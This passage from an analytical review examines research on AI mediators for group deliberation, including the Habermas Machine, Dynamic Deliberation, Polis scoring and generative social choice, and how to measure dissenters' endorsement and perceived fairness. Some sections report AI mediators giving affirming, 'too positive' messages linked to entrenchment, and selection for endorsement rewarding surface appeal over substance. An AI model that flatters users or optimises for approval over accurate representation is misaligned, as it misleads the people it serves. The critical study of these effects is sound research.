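The table also conflicts with the article's one-page summary, where Tessler and colleagues write that outside judges rated the machine's statements higher for "quality, clarity, informativeness, and perceived fairness". In the results section, they report no difference in whether a statement was a fair summary or whether it included the minority's view. The closest result to a fairness advantage for the machine is that its statements seemed less likely to represent the writer's own opinion. This is a kind of impartiality, but a statement can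 be free of its writer's opinions and still describe everyone else's poorly. The study supports the claim that outsiders found the AI fairer only in this narrower sense.

### The other experiments

The remaining experiments examine the machine's own process and what happens to people's views.

| Experiment | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Three main cohorts | 1,692 in 349 groups | Revised statements preferred to initial ones 64–68% of the time; group agreement up about eight points |
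| Critique exclusion | 245 in 50 groups | Statements that used the critiques ranked higher than statements that ignored them |
| Opinion exposure | 372 in 75 groups | No change in group agreement |
| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200, representative of the UK | Group agreement up again; opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions |

People often value something more because they have worked on it, so participants could have preferred the revised statements just because they had written critiques. In the critique exclusion experiment, which tested this, everyone wrote critiques and then ranked statements, some of which the machine had generated without receiving the critiques. Groups still ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, and this held after controlling for length. The critiques therefore improved the statements in participants' judgment, beyond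 any effect of the effort of writing them.

The group agreement index rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main cohorts. In the opinion exposure cohort, which had no mediator, the estimated change was −0.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in this cohort read each other's paragraphs but could not reply to them, although Tessler and colleagues describe them in the article's summary as having "directly exchanged views, unmediated". The experiment therefore does not compare the machine with a conversation.

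Conversation might well do better than reading. In the charity experiments by Parisi and colleagues, where groups of three talked in real time, the average consensus score rose by 28.9 points in the condition labeled "None". But dividing a budget leaves more room for compromise than a yes-or-no policy question, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

An exploratory analysis of the human-mediator experiment suggests that convergence does not require an AI. Tessler and colleagues found that views also converged, to a similar degree, in rounds where the mediator's statement beat the machine's. They suggest that the process of caucus mediation may be responsible, whoever writes the statement. Nobody in this experiment wrote critiques, so the effort of critiquing is also a less likely explanation for the convergence in the main cohorts. But participants in these rounds had read both statements,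 so the machine's text may have influenced them even when they ranked it second. The rounds that a mediator won also probably contained unusually good human statements.

In the first main cohort, participants who endorsed the final statement more strongly also moved more towards the other members' initial views. Tessler and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a good statement of common ground lets people shift their perspective. The causation could also run the other way, because someone already moving towards the group's view will find the group's statement easier to endorse.

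To check whether the machine favoured majorities, the researchers used a language model to place each opinion and statement on a scale from "disagree" to "agree". These placements correlated at 0.64 with the participants' own ratings, and 96% of the statements fell within the range of their group's opinions. Minority members made up 29% of a group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, matching their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones, apparently because dissenters used the critique round to object.

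### Five shifts in the citizens' assembly

The 200 members of the virtual assembly met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023. These are the five positions on which opinion shifted across the sample:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after | *p*-value for the change in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | < .001 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% | < .001 |
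| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | < .05 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | < .05 |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | < .05 |

Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant. With nine questions, the strict threshold is again .0056, and only the shifts on prisons and asylum are certain to pass it. Tessler and colleagues call the evidence for the other three more marginal. National pride gained as many supporters as prison reform, but the evidence for a shift was weaker, which can happen when many people cross the midpoint of the scale by a single step.

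Support rose both for admitting asylum seekers and for national pride, so a consistent left or right lean in the machine is unlikely to explain the shifts. A general tendency to agree is harder to rule out. All five shifts were towards agreeing with the position as the researchers worded it, and people who have just spent an hour looking for common ground may be readier to agree with whatever they read next. Researchers could test this by giving half of the participants the opposite wording, or by adding a second sample of 200 people who discuss the same questions without the machine. The assembly had no such comparison group.

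### How demanding the human benchmark was

The comparison with human mediators had a sound basic design. The same people judged the AI and human statements on the same question, so differences between groups could not favour either side. The 75 mediators were chosen at random and wrote up to 300 statements in total, so the result doesn't depend on one or two poor writers.

However, the mediators were beginners, whom Tessler and colleagues describe as "incentivized but nonprofessional". They had joined an online study like the other participants and learned the task from instructions. A professional might produce a better statement, particularly where the outside raters found the mediators weakest. Part of a professional's job is to keep their own views out of the summary, which an untrained person with an opinion on votes at 16 can easily fail to do.

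But professional mediators usually ask the participants questions, and much of their skill is in doing so. They might ask Ewan which adult responsibilities he means, and discover that he would be satisfied if 16-year-olds could serve on juries. Neither the machine nor the mediators in the study could do that, because they had only five short texts to work from. Under the same restrictions, a professional might do only slightly better than a beginner, but one who could talk to the participants might do much better than either.

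The two sides also had different resources. The machine wrote 16 drafts for every statement and chose among them using a model of each participant's preferences. The mediator had several minutes and no forecast of how the group would vote. Being able to produce many drafts quickly is an advantage of the technology, but it means the study compared a person with a complete system of drafting and selection. If the mediators could have written three drafts each and tested them on a few readers, the 12-point gap might have been smaller.

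The missing critique round also limits the comparison. Participants compared the machine's first attempt with the mediator's first attempt, which is fair to both. Participants in the main cohorts then preferred the machine's revisions to its first attempts about two-thirds of the time. Adding that improvement to the machine's lead over humans would be a mistake, because the mediators received no critiques to respond to. The study has no data on whether people are better or worse than a language model at working out what an objection is really about.

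Tessler and colleagues write that the main opportunity lies in AI mediation that is quick, fair and possible on a large scale, not in its "potentially 'superhuman'" quality. For that purpose, an AI that matched a briefed beginner within seconds would already be useful, because an organiser could run a thousand groups at once even with far fewer than a thousand human mediators available to hire.

### Training on the measure that decides the contest

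The researchers designed the machine to maximise endorsement and then compared it with humans on endorsement, which gave it a further advantage. This affects how to interpret its score, because selecting output for a high score on a measure may increase both what the measure is supposed to track and anything else that raises the score.

In a simple model, a draft's endorsement is the sum of its substance (how well it captures the group's common ground) and its surface appeal (such as length or smooth phrasing). The two are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1 across drafts, so endorsement has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The most endorsed of 16 random drafts is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which is 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 points. Half of this gain is substance and half is surface appeal. Someone who treats endorsement as a measure of substance would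 think that selection had improved the statement by 2.5 points, when it had improved it by 1.25.

If surface appeal varies twice as much as substance, the standard deviation of endorsement becomes √5, or 2.24, and the selected draft is about 4.0 points above the mean. Only a fifth of this, 0.8 points, comes from substance.

| | Gain in endorsement | Gain in substance |
|---|---|---|
| Surface appeal varies as much as substance | 2.5 | 1.25 |
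| Surface appeal varies twice as much | 4.0 | 0.8 |

The second machine's statements get more endorsement but are worse. Optimising for endorsement makes the endorsement score a poor measure of their quality, but it doesn't necessarily make the statements bad, since in both cases the selected draft is still better than a typical one.

Length is one confirmed source of surface appeal in the study, and the researchers could control for it by counting words. Tone, fluency and tactful hedging are harder to measure. The machine also learned from the recorded preferences of more than two thousand people, which was far more feedback than the mediators had. The mediators wanted to please their groups because their bonuses depended on it, but they had only a page of instructions.

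Participants' quality ratings have the same weakness, because the researchers trained the writing model on highly rated statements and the predictor partly on the ratings themselves. The machine performed well on 12 topics held out of the training data, which is good evidence that it had not merely memorised how to handle particular questions. But this doesn't show that people endorse statements for good reasons, because an ability to write pleasing phrases would carry over to new topics just as well.

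Measures that played no part in training provide better evidence, and the study has two. The first is the group agreement index, which rose although nobody had trained the machine to change anyone's position. The second is a set of outside ratings, which favour the machine on clarity and informativeness but show no clear advantage on whether the statement was a fair summary, the criterion closest to a mediator's task. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the machine and the mediators were equally fair, but it does mean that the machine's lead was clearest on what it had been most directly trained to do.

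Enríquez and colleagues argue more generally that AI systems designed to maximise user satisfaction will undermine deliberation, because users may prefer validation to productive disagreement. They cite experiments in which two chatbots were equally biased in opposite directions, but people considered only the one that disagreed with them biased. The Habermas Machine is partly protected against this because everyone in a group receives the same text, so a statement that flattered Ana's view would lose Ewan's vote. Vague wording doesn't have this drawback, since each reader can interpret it favourably. Outside raters judged the machine's statements more informative than the mediators', which is some reassurance that the machine had not simply become vague.

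In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), an experiment without that protection, an AI or a human mediator talked privately with people to prepare them for a negotiation. The two did about equally well on short-term self-reports. But 36.6% of the AI's messages contained affirming content, compared with 18.9% of the human mediators', and users often commented that the AI was "too positive". After talking to the AI, people rated the issues in dispute as slightly more important than before (by 0.20 points on average), while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important (by 0.36 points). The researchers interpret the first change as entrenchment and the second as growing flexibility, and they rewrote the AI's instructions to make it push back more. The link between affirmation and entrenchment is a correlation, but people's own reports of how well they had prepared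 did not reflect the difference between the two groups.

### Newer models and professional mediators

Chinchilla, the model underlying the Habermas Machine, was old by the time the article appeared in October 2024. Tessler and colleagues found that their system predicted participants' rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and more recent model that they gave instructions but no special training. This test did not compare how well the models wrote. They expected that a larger model with the same training would improve their results.

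As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the human comparison with a model from 2025 or 2026, or with professional mediators. Current language models write much better than Chinchilla, so a rerun may well find a wider gap between AI and beginners. But better prose alone may not be enough to widen it, because the predicted election contributed most to endorsement. Tessler and colleagues (2026) note that someone could build a similar machine by giving ordinary chatbots suitable instructions, but its performance would depend on how well those chatbots predict what particular people will accept.

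The findings on minority views may not carry over either. Enríquez and colleagues cite research in which language models' summaries systematically underrepresented minority views and changed with the order of the input opinions. An organiser who simply asks a chatbot to summarise a discussion can't assume dissenters will get the weight they had in the Habermas Machine's statements.

More recent experiments still don't compare AI mediators with trained human mediators. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), AI mediators calmed heated disputes and helped the parties find joint gains, but had no significant effect on how often talks ended in an impasse. The human mediators were again novices from a crowdsourcing platform, and the researchers state that a comparison with trained mediators would be needed before any use in high-stakes professional settings. OpenAI's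 language model GPT-4o played the buyer in every dispute, so the results may not apply when both parties are human.

Parisi and colleagues tested newer models as facilitators. Average consensus scores rose by 17.3 points in groups with GPT-5 mini, 26.2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 27.9 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Each estimate has a standard error of about four points, so the difference between the highest and the lowest could be due to chance. In a second experiment, scores rose by 28.9 points in the "None" condition, so the models may not have caused the agreement that their groups reached.

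### Dynamic Deliberation

The Habermas Machine produces a statement at the end of a private process. Researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab have tried using consensus statements in the middle of a discussion, to give people something to build on. Their premise was that online political discussions tend to stagnate, with participants repeating familiar arguments. *Beyond Moderation*, a working paper, reports a test of their method, called Dynamic Deliberation, which they developed for an online platform they created with MIT's GOV/LAB.

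Participants first rate an issue from 0 to 100. They then post comments of up to 280 characters and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's comments. The platform does not allow direct replies, which prevents quarrels but also means that nobody can answer an objection directly. After the first round, the AI writes a statement of the main point the group seems to agree on, and participants vote on it. The AI also proposes a more specific question for the next round, meant to extend the agreement. In the control condition, people continue with the original question. At the end, everyone rates the issue again.

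If a group were discussing whether the voting age should be 16, for instance, the AI might find that most comments support better political education whatever the voting age. It could offer that as a consensus statement and then prompt the group to discuss what the lessons should cover before anyone votes at 16. The control group would keep discussing the original question.

The researchers found that AI facilitation led to more nuanced conversations, and that participants preferred both the conversations and their outcomes. The effects were strongest among people whose initial views were the most extreme. This is encouraging, because a method that worked only on moderates would be of little use in a divided group. However, people who begin near the end of a scale have more room to move towards the middle than away from it, so the relevant comparison is with extreme participants in the control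 condition.

The measures of nuance included how many topics the comments covered and how varied their vocabulary was. A new question will tend to increase both, whoever writes it. People asked about school lessons, for example, will use different words from those they used about the voting age. The control groups received no new question, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI's choice of question from the effect of having a second question at all. It also can't separate the effect of the new question from that of the consensus statement, since the same groups received both.

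Jiaxin Pei, who works on the platform's AI, was more enthusiastic in The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025). He said that with an AI moderator the final petition was "overwhelmingly" positive (the newspaper inserted the word "positive"), and he took this to suggest that AI facilitation can help large groups produce higher-quality results. If he meant that participants liked the petition, this is again evidence of endorsement, and a separate argument is needed to show that endorsement indicates quality.

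Enríquez and colleagues, including Pei and two other members of the platform's team, distinguish AI that finds consensus among statements people have written from AI that writes consensus statements itself. They consider the first safer, because the second risks replacing the deliberation it is meant to support. The difference also affects measurement. If software finds that 80% of participants agree with a comment one of them wrote, anyone can check the comment and the votes. If an AI writes the statement, its wording may have created some of the agreement. The Habermas Machine and Dynamic Deliberation both write consensus statements, although participants can vote on the result.

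Dynamic Deliberation has not been tested against humans, as the Habermas Machine was against human mediators. A stronger test would randomly assign groups to receive a second question from the AI, from a human facilitator, or adapted from the participants' own most popular comment. Because all three conditions would move the discussion on, any remaining advantage for the AI groups would come from the direction the AI chose.

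## Whether dissenting minorities endorse the result

Participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, but that figure pools everyone in a group, so it doesn't show what the one or two dissenters thought of it. The dissenters' ratings are a harder test for a mediator, because a statement that leans towards the majority will please most of the group.

### Four things that people mean by acceptance

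A dissenting minority may see its view included in the text, endorse the text, accept the outcome as binding while still disagreeing (which political scientists call losers' consent), or change its mind. Writers on deliberation often don't distinguish these outcomes, but each can happen without the others, as the group of five shows.

Suppose the group's statement reads, "We support votes at 16. One of us thinks voters should first take on full adult responsibilities, but the rest of us find this unconvincing." The statement includes an accurate description of Ewan's view, but he rates it 2, still opposes the change, and would ignore the decision if he could.

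Now suppose the statement reads, "Schools should teach more about politics." Ewan gives it a 6, though it doesn't mention his objection to votes at 16. He still opposes the policy and would campaign to reverse it if the others adopted it.

As an example of losers' consent, suppose the group votes 4–1 to lower the voting age to 16 and publishes a statement that omits Ewan's objection. Ewan rates the statement 1 and would still vote against the change. But he thinks the vote has settled the matter, and he offers to help 16-year-olds register.

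Dev could change his mind about the proposal without accepting the statement or the group's authority. He drops his objection about interest in politics, and his rating of the proposal goes from 3 to 6. But he rates the statement 2 because it doesn't mention his old worry and relies entirely on Ben's claim about habit, which Dev doesn't believe. He also thinks that five people recruited online have no authority to decide anything.

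| What may be true of a dissenter | How researchers can check it |
|---|---|
| The text includes their view | Outside readers compare the text with what the dissenter first wrote |
| They endorse the text | The dissenter rates the statement |
| They accept an outcome they disagree with | Researchers ask those who still disagree whether they will abide by it, or observe whether they do |
| They have changed their mind | The dissenter rates the original question before and after |

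Losers' consent is the hardest of these to study in an experiment. Tessler and colleagues (2026) describe an AI mediator's statements as proposals that people can revise, approve or reject, not as binding policies. Nobody in the Habermas Machine sessions lost a real decision, so the sessions could not test whether losers would accept the result. Tessler and colleagues also leave open whether people would deliberate in good faith if the political stakes were real. Researchers can ask participants to imagine losing, but an imagined defeat is easier to accept than a real one.

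### Mean endorsement and lowest endorsement

Suppose the group of five rates two statements. The first supports letting people vote at 16 in all elections and gets 7, 7, 7, 6 and 2. The second supports trying this in local elections and gets 5 from everyone. The first has the higher mean (5.8 against 5), and the second has the higher minimum (5 against 2).

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, used a family of formulas that includes both rules. Their system was the forerunner of the Habermas Machine. It predicted how far each member would agree with a draft, then combined the predictions with a social welfare function, a formula that turns individual ratings into one score for the group:

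W = (average of *u*^(1 − α))^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

Here *u* is a person's rating and α sets how much extra weight the low ratings get. When α is 0, W is the ordinary mean, which economists call the utilitarian rule. When α is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the geometric mean (the fifth root of the product of five ratings) replaces it. As α grows towards infinity, W approaches the lowest rating, which is called the Rawlsian rule after Rawls's argument for choosing whatever is best for the worst-off member.

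| α | All elections (7, 7, 7, 6, 2) | Local trial (5, 5, 5, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 5.80 | 5 |
| 1 (geometric mean) | 5.28 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.57 | 5 |
| Infinity (minimum) | 2 | 5 |

The trial overtakes the other statement between α = 1 and α = 2. Calculation can't determine the right α, because the choice depends on how much four people's enthusiasm should count against one person's rejection.

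The minimum depends on group size. If one person in ten would reject any statement on a topic, a group of five has a 41% chance of including such a person (1 − 0.9^5), and a group of 100 is almost certain to. A lower minimum in the larger group would therefore not be evidence about the mediator's performance. The minimum also gives each member a veto, which rewards exaggeration. Tessler and colleagues (2026) raise this problem about welfare functions in general, because these functions all assume that one person's strength of feeling can be compared directly with another's.

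The Habermas Machine avoids that assumption by using predicted rankings, but this gives a lone dissenter less influence than the minimum rule would. If Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev all have the same favourite, it wins whatever Ewan thinks of it, whereas under the minimum rule his rating could decide the result. Tessler and colleagues note that designers could adjust the rule to give minority views more weight.

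The lowest rating may not come from the minority. Ana, who wants votes at 16 in all elections, might find a local trial insulting and rate it 2, while Ewan, who is in the minority, rates it 5. The mean rating among people who held the less common position at the start measures dissenters' endorsement directly. When the five members rated their statement 6, 6, 6, 5 and 5, the original supporters averaged 6 and the original opponents averaged 5.

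### Bakker and colleagues' tests

Bakker and colleagues recruited 3,211 people in the UK, in 746 groups, to write opinions on political questions and rate the statements that a language model produced from them. The system chose each statement from 16 drafts by predicted welfare. The researchers compared the version that maximised the predicted mean rating with simpler versions of the model. Both the group's mean rating and its lowest rating were higher for this version, so the gain did not come at the expense of the least satisfied member.

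On about half of the questions in the main test, at least one member disagreed with the others at the start. In 40.8% of these cases, the system produced a statement that everyone in the group at least somewhat agreed with, compared with 31.9% for the same model without the selection step and 33.8% for a model that had only been given instructions. These figures measure endorsement of a new text, which may have been easier to accept than the original proposal because it claimed less.

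Bakker and colleagues found that choosing drafts by the Rawlsian rule, which maximizes the lowest predicted rating, did not raise the lowest actual rating further, contrary to their expectation. They compared drafts chosen by the mean, the geometric mean and the minimum, and no rule had a reliable advantage on the measure it was meant to maximize. The only statistically significant difference was that drafts chosen for the highest mean had a higher minimum rating than drafts chosen for the highest minimum. The researchers suggest that drafts with a high mean already tend to satisfy dissenters. Prediction error may also have contributed, because averaging five predictions cancels out some of the errors, while the lowest of the five can be low just because the system misjudged one person. A designer who wants to protect dissenters therefore can't assume that a rule meant to protect them will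 work, and has to check the dissenters' actual ratings.

In another test, the researchers withheld one or two of the five opinions from the model without telling the participants, then asked all five people to rate the result. People whose opinions were withheld rated their agreement 0.47 points lower on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). They rated the statement's quality only 0.10 points lower, a gap that could be due to chance. The drop in agreement suggests that the model was drawing on the opinions it received rather than writing statements that would please anyone.

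This is good evidence that including a person's opinion increases their endorsement, but the average of 0.47 covers both majority and minority members. If the model isn't given Ben's opinion, Ana's and Carla's will still move the statement towards votes at 16, but if it isn't given Ewan's, nobody else's is likely to mention adult responsibilities. Omitting a dissenter's opinion could therefore lower their endorsement by much more than half a point. Researchers could test this by splitting the same comparison by initial position.

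### What a weight in a text embedding shows

Researchers used text embeddings to find that the Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar numbers. This lets researchers estimate how close a statement is to each side's opinions.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each text is represented by one number. If the majority's opinions average 0.8, the minority's average 0.2, and the statement is at 0.62, the minority's weight is (0.8 − 0.62) ÷ (0.8 − 0.2), or 0.3. In a group where 30% held the minority view, that weight would look exactly proportional.

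A statement can resemble a minority member's opinion without that person endorsing it. One that discusses adult responsibilities at length and then dismisses them could lie close to Ewan's opinion, but he would dislike it. A proposal to lower the ages for voting and jury service together might win him over, even though nobody had mentioned juries and the embedding might place it far from all five opinions. Tessler and colleagues (2026) accept that the measure is imperfect because common ground often comes from new framings that go beyond the initial opinions. The weight is evidence that the minority's view appears in the text. To learn whether it also predicts endorsement, researchers could check whether minority members give higher ratings when their weight is higher.

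### Group-informed consensus on Polis

With hundreds of participants, the lowest rating is useless and a simple majority can override everyone else. Polis, an open-source platform that informed Taiwan's national policy on ride-sharing, scores comments by opinion group instead. Participants write short comments and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The software then groups people who vote alike.

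The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the non-profit behind Polis, gives the formula for a comment's score:

group-informed consensus = product over all groups of (agrees + 1) ÷ (votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 give a neutral value of one half to a group that has not voted yet. Suppose everyone in two groups, one of 80 people and one of 20, votes on two statements.

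| | Agree in the group of 80 | Agree in the group of 20 | Overall | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 76 | 2 | 78% | 77/82 × 3/22 = 0.13 |
| Statement B | 52 | 14 | 66% | 53/82 × 15/22 = 0.44 |

Statement A is more popular, but the smaller group overwhelmingly rejects it. Statement B has majority support in both groups and scores more than three times as high. The measure is designed to produce this ranking, and the project describes it as a counter to the "tyranny of the majority".

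The score depends heavily on how the software divides people into groups. Suppose it had split the same 100 people into two groups of 50, with supporters of each statement divided equally between them. Statement A would score (40/52)², or 0.59, and Statement B (34/52)², or 0.43, which reverses their ranking even though no votes changed. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the measure can vary a lot with the choice of groups. The score also depends on the number of groups: 70% agreement in each of two large groups gives about 0.49, while 70% in each of five gives about 0.17.

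Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, compare the Polis score with that of Remesh, a platform the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya. Remesh typically uses groups that the organisers specify in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians, and takes the lowest approval rate in any group. The two scores can disagree about what counts as fair to both sides. Take groups of 70 and 30, and two statements that each win 60 votes:

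| | Approve in the group of 70 | Approve in the group of 30 | Remesh (lowest rate) | Polis (product, without the added 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even support | 42 (60%) | 18 (60%) | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Minority favourite | 30 (43%) | 30 (100%) | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The second statement has the higher product, even though most of the larger group doesn't support it. Multiplying the rates amounts to counting pairs of supporters from opposite groups, and the second statement has 900 such pairs (30 × 30), while the first has 756 (42 × 18). A high Polis score therefore doesn't guarantee majority support in every group.

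Blair and colleagues object mainly that both platforms rely on one fixed division of the participants. They propose using every comment as a dividing line. To score a statement, they combine its approval rate among people who approved some other comment with its rate among people who didn't, then average the results over all the comments. They report that their scores held up much better than the Polis score when many votes were missing, as is usual on such platforms. But an average over comments gives more weight to disputes that attract more comments. If 40 comments concern parking and one concerns a minority's right to worship, a statement that this minority rejects could still score well.

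### Does Polis produce an illusion of consensus?

Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, argues that it does. She contrasts the idea that people reach consensus by talking to each other with the idea, which she attributes to the developers of Polis, that consensus already exists in the pattern of votes and software only has to find it. Polis participants, like those in Dynamic Deliberation, can't reply to comments, so a comment can attract agreement from every group without anyone having answered an objection to it.

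She quotes Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a Dutch civic association that tried Polis once and stopped, partly over data protection concerns. He doubted that "consensus" was the right word, because the statements Polis identified had no substantive connection with one another. His group couldn't work out what it had supposedly agreed on.

Connor's best evidence comes from an experiment in which the team that develops Polis gave Anthropic's model Claude data from a 2018 Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and asked it to write comments likely to achieve consensus. One of its comments was "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community". The comments that residents had agreed on were far more specific. By 509 votes to 23, they wanted officials with connections to a project to abstain from voting on it, and by 481 to 17 they wanted more competitive internet rates. Claude's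 comments omitted the complaints about officials and developers. Several said what "we" should do, which Connor reads as making the public responsible for the changes it wants, whereas the residents' comments mostly made demands of local government. A resident who had complained about officials or developers might well click "agree" on one of Claude's comments, but they would be endorsing a comment that left out their view.

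The residents never voted on Claude's comments, so nobody knows how they would have scored. The developers published the experiment in 2023, and a current model told to be specific would probably do better. Claude also worked from its own general summary, which already left out the street names and the internet companies. The vagueness may therefore have come from this particular design.

The Computational Democracy Project did not respond when Connor tried to contact it, but its own descriptions of the platform partly answer Connor's objection. The project's *Polis* calls the platform a technology for survey research, and *Opinion Groups* says the aim is to find "common ground or rough consensus". Survey respondents don't need to talk to one another, and a count of 509 to 23 does show how the participants voted. If Polis is a survey, Connor's objection applies to anyone who presents the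 result as the outcome of a deliberation. But the project invites that reading by also calling Polis a platform for conversation. A vote on Polis is evidence that someone endorses a text, but it doesn't measure losers' consent or changes of mind.

### Representing a minority with its own statement

All these measures apply to a single text that has to serve the whole group. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) instead use a language model to produce a slate of statements, which may contradict each other. The slate is meant to represent opinions in proportion to how many people hold them.

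The standard is balanced justified representation. With 100 people and a slate of five statements, each statement has to represent 20 people. The slate meets the standard if people can be assigned to statements without leaving a neglected coalition. A neglected coalition is a group of at least 20 people who would all rate the same other statement at or above a certain level, but all rate their assigned statements below it.

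Suppose 80 of the 100 people support votes at 16, 20 oppose it, and all five statements on the slate are in favour. Each opponent would give "keep the voting age at 18" a 6, but give their assigned statement a 2 at most. Twenty opponents are enough to make the slate fail. If there were only 15, the same slate could pass, although they would be no better represented.

The procedure builds the slate one statement at a time:

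1. The language model looks for a statement that some 20 people would all rate highly, judged by the least satisfied of them.
2. The procedure adds this statement to the slate and sets aside the 20 people who like it most.
3. It repeats the search among the people who remain, until there are five statements.

Fish and colleagues prove that this procedure always meets the standard if the model writes the best possible statements and predicts everyone's ratings perfectly. Real models do neither. When the researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on ratings it had not seen, its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. When two ratings differed, it predicted which was higher 86.7% of the time.

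For a revised version of the paper, the researchers surveyed 100 US residents about abortion in August 2024 and generated five statements from the answers. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but support for legal access in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated these statements, along with five that GPT-4o had written when simply asked for a slate.

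| | Fish and colleagues' procedure | GPT-4o asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of assigned statement (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People it captured "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| People it captured less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest coalition found that preferred a statement from the other slate (20 would violate the standard) | 5 | 9 |

The 84% is high partly because of how the researchers assigned people to statements. They made the assignments after seeing the ratings, and chose the balanced assignment with the highest average. Each person therefore had to like only one statement out of five, and the average rating across all ten statements was just 2.74. The result shows that the slate covered the range of opinion well, but not that people who oppose abortion endorsed the pro-choice statements or would accept a law based on them. The advantage over simply asking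 GPT-4o was also small.

The coalition of five was too small for the guarantee to cover. All five said that a statement calling for abortion to be a crime in every case captured their view "exceptionally", and none rated their assigned statement that highly. At 5% of the sample, they were too few to claim one of the slate's five places. A slate of 20 statements would have had room for them, but fewer people would read it. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants vote on the slate alongside statements written by other participants, and adopt it only if the votes reveal no neglected coalition. This check uses people's real ratings, so it doesn't depend on the model's predictions.

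The length of each statement also matters. The follow-up paper *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) gives the example of nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. A slate with two equally long statements, one for each side, would make the opinions look equally common. The paper's version of the standard gives the nine people 90% of the words. A system based on this version was tested on drug reviews and a Polis deliberation, and it outperformed four simpler methods on user satisfaction and proportionality. Proportional space shows readers how common each opinion is, but a lone dissenter with an unfamiliar argument may need more than a tenth of the words to explain it.

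### Practical problems in measuring dissenters

Small groups contain few dissenters, so researchers have to pool dissenters from many groups. If 30% of the population opposes a proposal, a random group of five will include no opponents 17% of the time (0.7^5), and otherwise usually one or two. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the mean rating of 20 dissenters has a margin of error of about 0.66 points, which is larger than the effect in Bakker and colleagues' test of withheld opinions. With 200 dissenters, the margin falls to about 0.21.

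Dissenters may also leave before the final survey. Suppose a study starts with 40 of them, and by the end 20 would rate the statement 6 and 20 would rate it 2, for a mean of 4. If ten of those who would rate it 2 quit, the mean among the rest is 4.67, and the statement appears to have more support because unhappy participants left. Researchers can show how much this could matter by filling in the missing ratings with the lowest and highest possible values, which here gives means of 3.75 and 5.25. Data cleaning can have a similar effect. Fish and colleagues point out that Bakker and colleagues discarded about a third of their participants for rating the same statements inconsistently. There is no sign that these were mainly dissenters, but studies should report how many dissenters they exclude.

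Measured endorsement among dissenters also depends on when researchers identify the minority. If they define dissenters as people who reject the final statement, endorsement will be low by definition, no matter how many opponents the statement won over. Defining dissenters by their starting positions avoids this problem but misses anyone who began in the majority and came to object during the discussion.

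A minority can also be a social group instead of a set of people who share an opinion. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* says there is no one "right way" to detect groups, and that organisers can define them by responses to hand-picked comments. Suppose Statement B, with its Polis score of 0.44, is about policing, and ten of the 100 participants belong to an ethnic minority that the police stop unusually often. Eight of them are in the larger opinion group and two in the smaller, and only one of the ten agrees with the statement. The score is still 0.44, because the other nine are among the 34 people who didn't agree. Treating the ten as a separate group would show how few of them agree, but the software won't do so unless they also vote differently from everyone else on many other comments. An organiser who wants to know what they think has to decide before the vote to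 count them separately, and has to recruit enough of them for the result to be meaningful.

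## Whether participants find the process fair

A dissenter like Ewan may accept losing a vote if he thinks he lost fairly, so organisers often end a deliberation by asking participants how fair it was. Perceived fairness is a participant's own judgment of how the process treated people. The concept comes from research on procedural justice, which studies the fairness of procedures separately from that of their results. The psychologist Tom Tyler, who studied why people obey the police and the courts, emphasised four parts of perceived fairness.

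| Part | What it means | Example of a survey item |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | People can put their case | "I had enough chance to say what I think." |
| Neutrality | The same rules apply to everyone | "The mediator did not favour either side." |
| Respect | People receive courtesy and serious attention | "The process took my views seriously." |
| Trust in the decision-maker | Whoever is in charge means to do right by people | "Those in charge wanted a fair result." |

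The last item is ambiguous when an AI system runs the discussion. Ewan might trust the council that organised it but not the company that trained the model, so a survey should ask about each separately.

### Perceived fairness, satisfaction and actual fairness

A participant can dislike the group's statement and still think the process was fair, or like the statement and think the process was rigged in their favour. In practice, the two judgments influence each other. Suppose participants whose side won rate the fairness of the process 6.1 out of 7 on average, and those whose side lost rate it 4.3. The losing side may have given lower ratings because they disliked the result, or because the process treated them worse. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking about fairness before anyone sees the final statement.

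Perceived fairness can also differ from actual fairness. In 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley reported that people considered a procedure fairer if they could give their opinion, even when they gave it after the decision. An AI mediator that collected everyone's critiques and then discarded them might still get high ratings for letting participants express their views.

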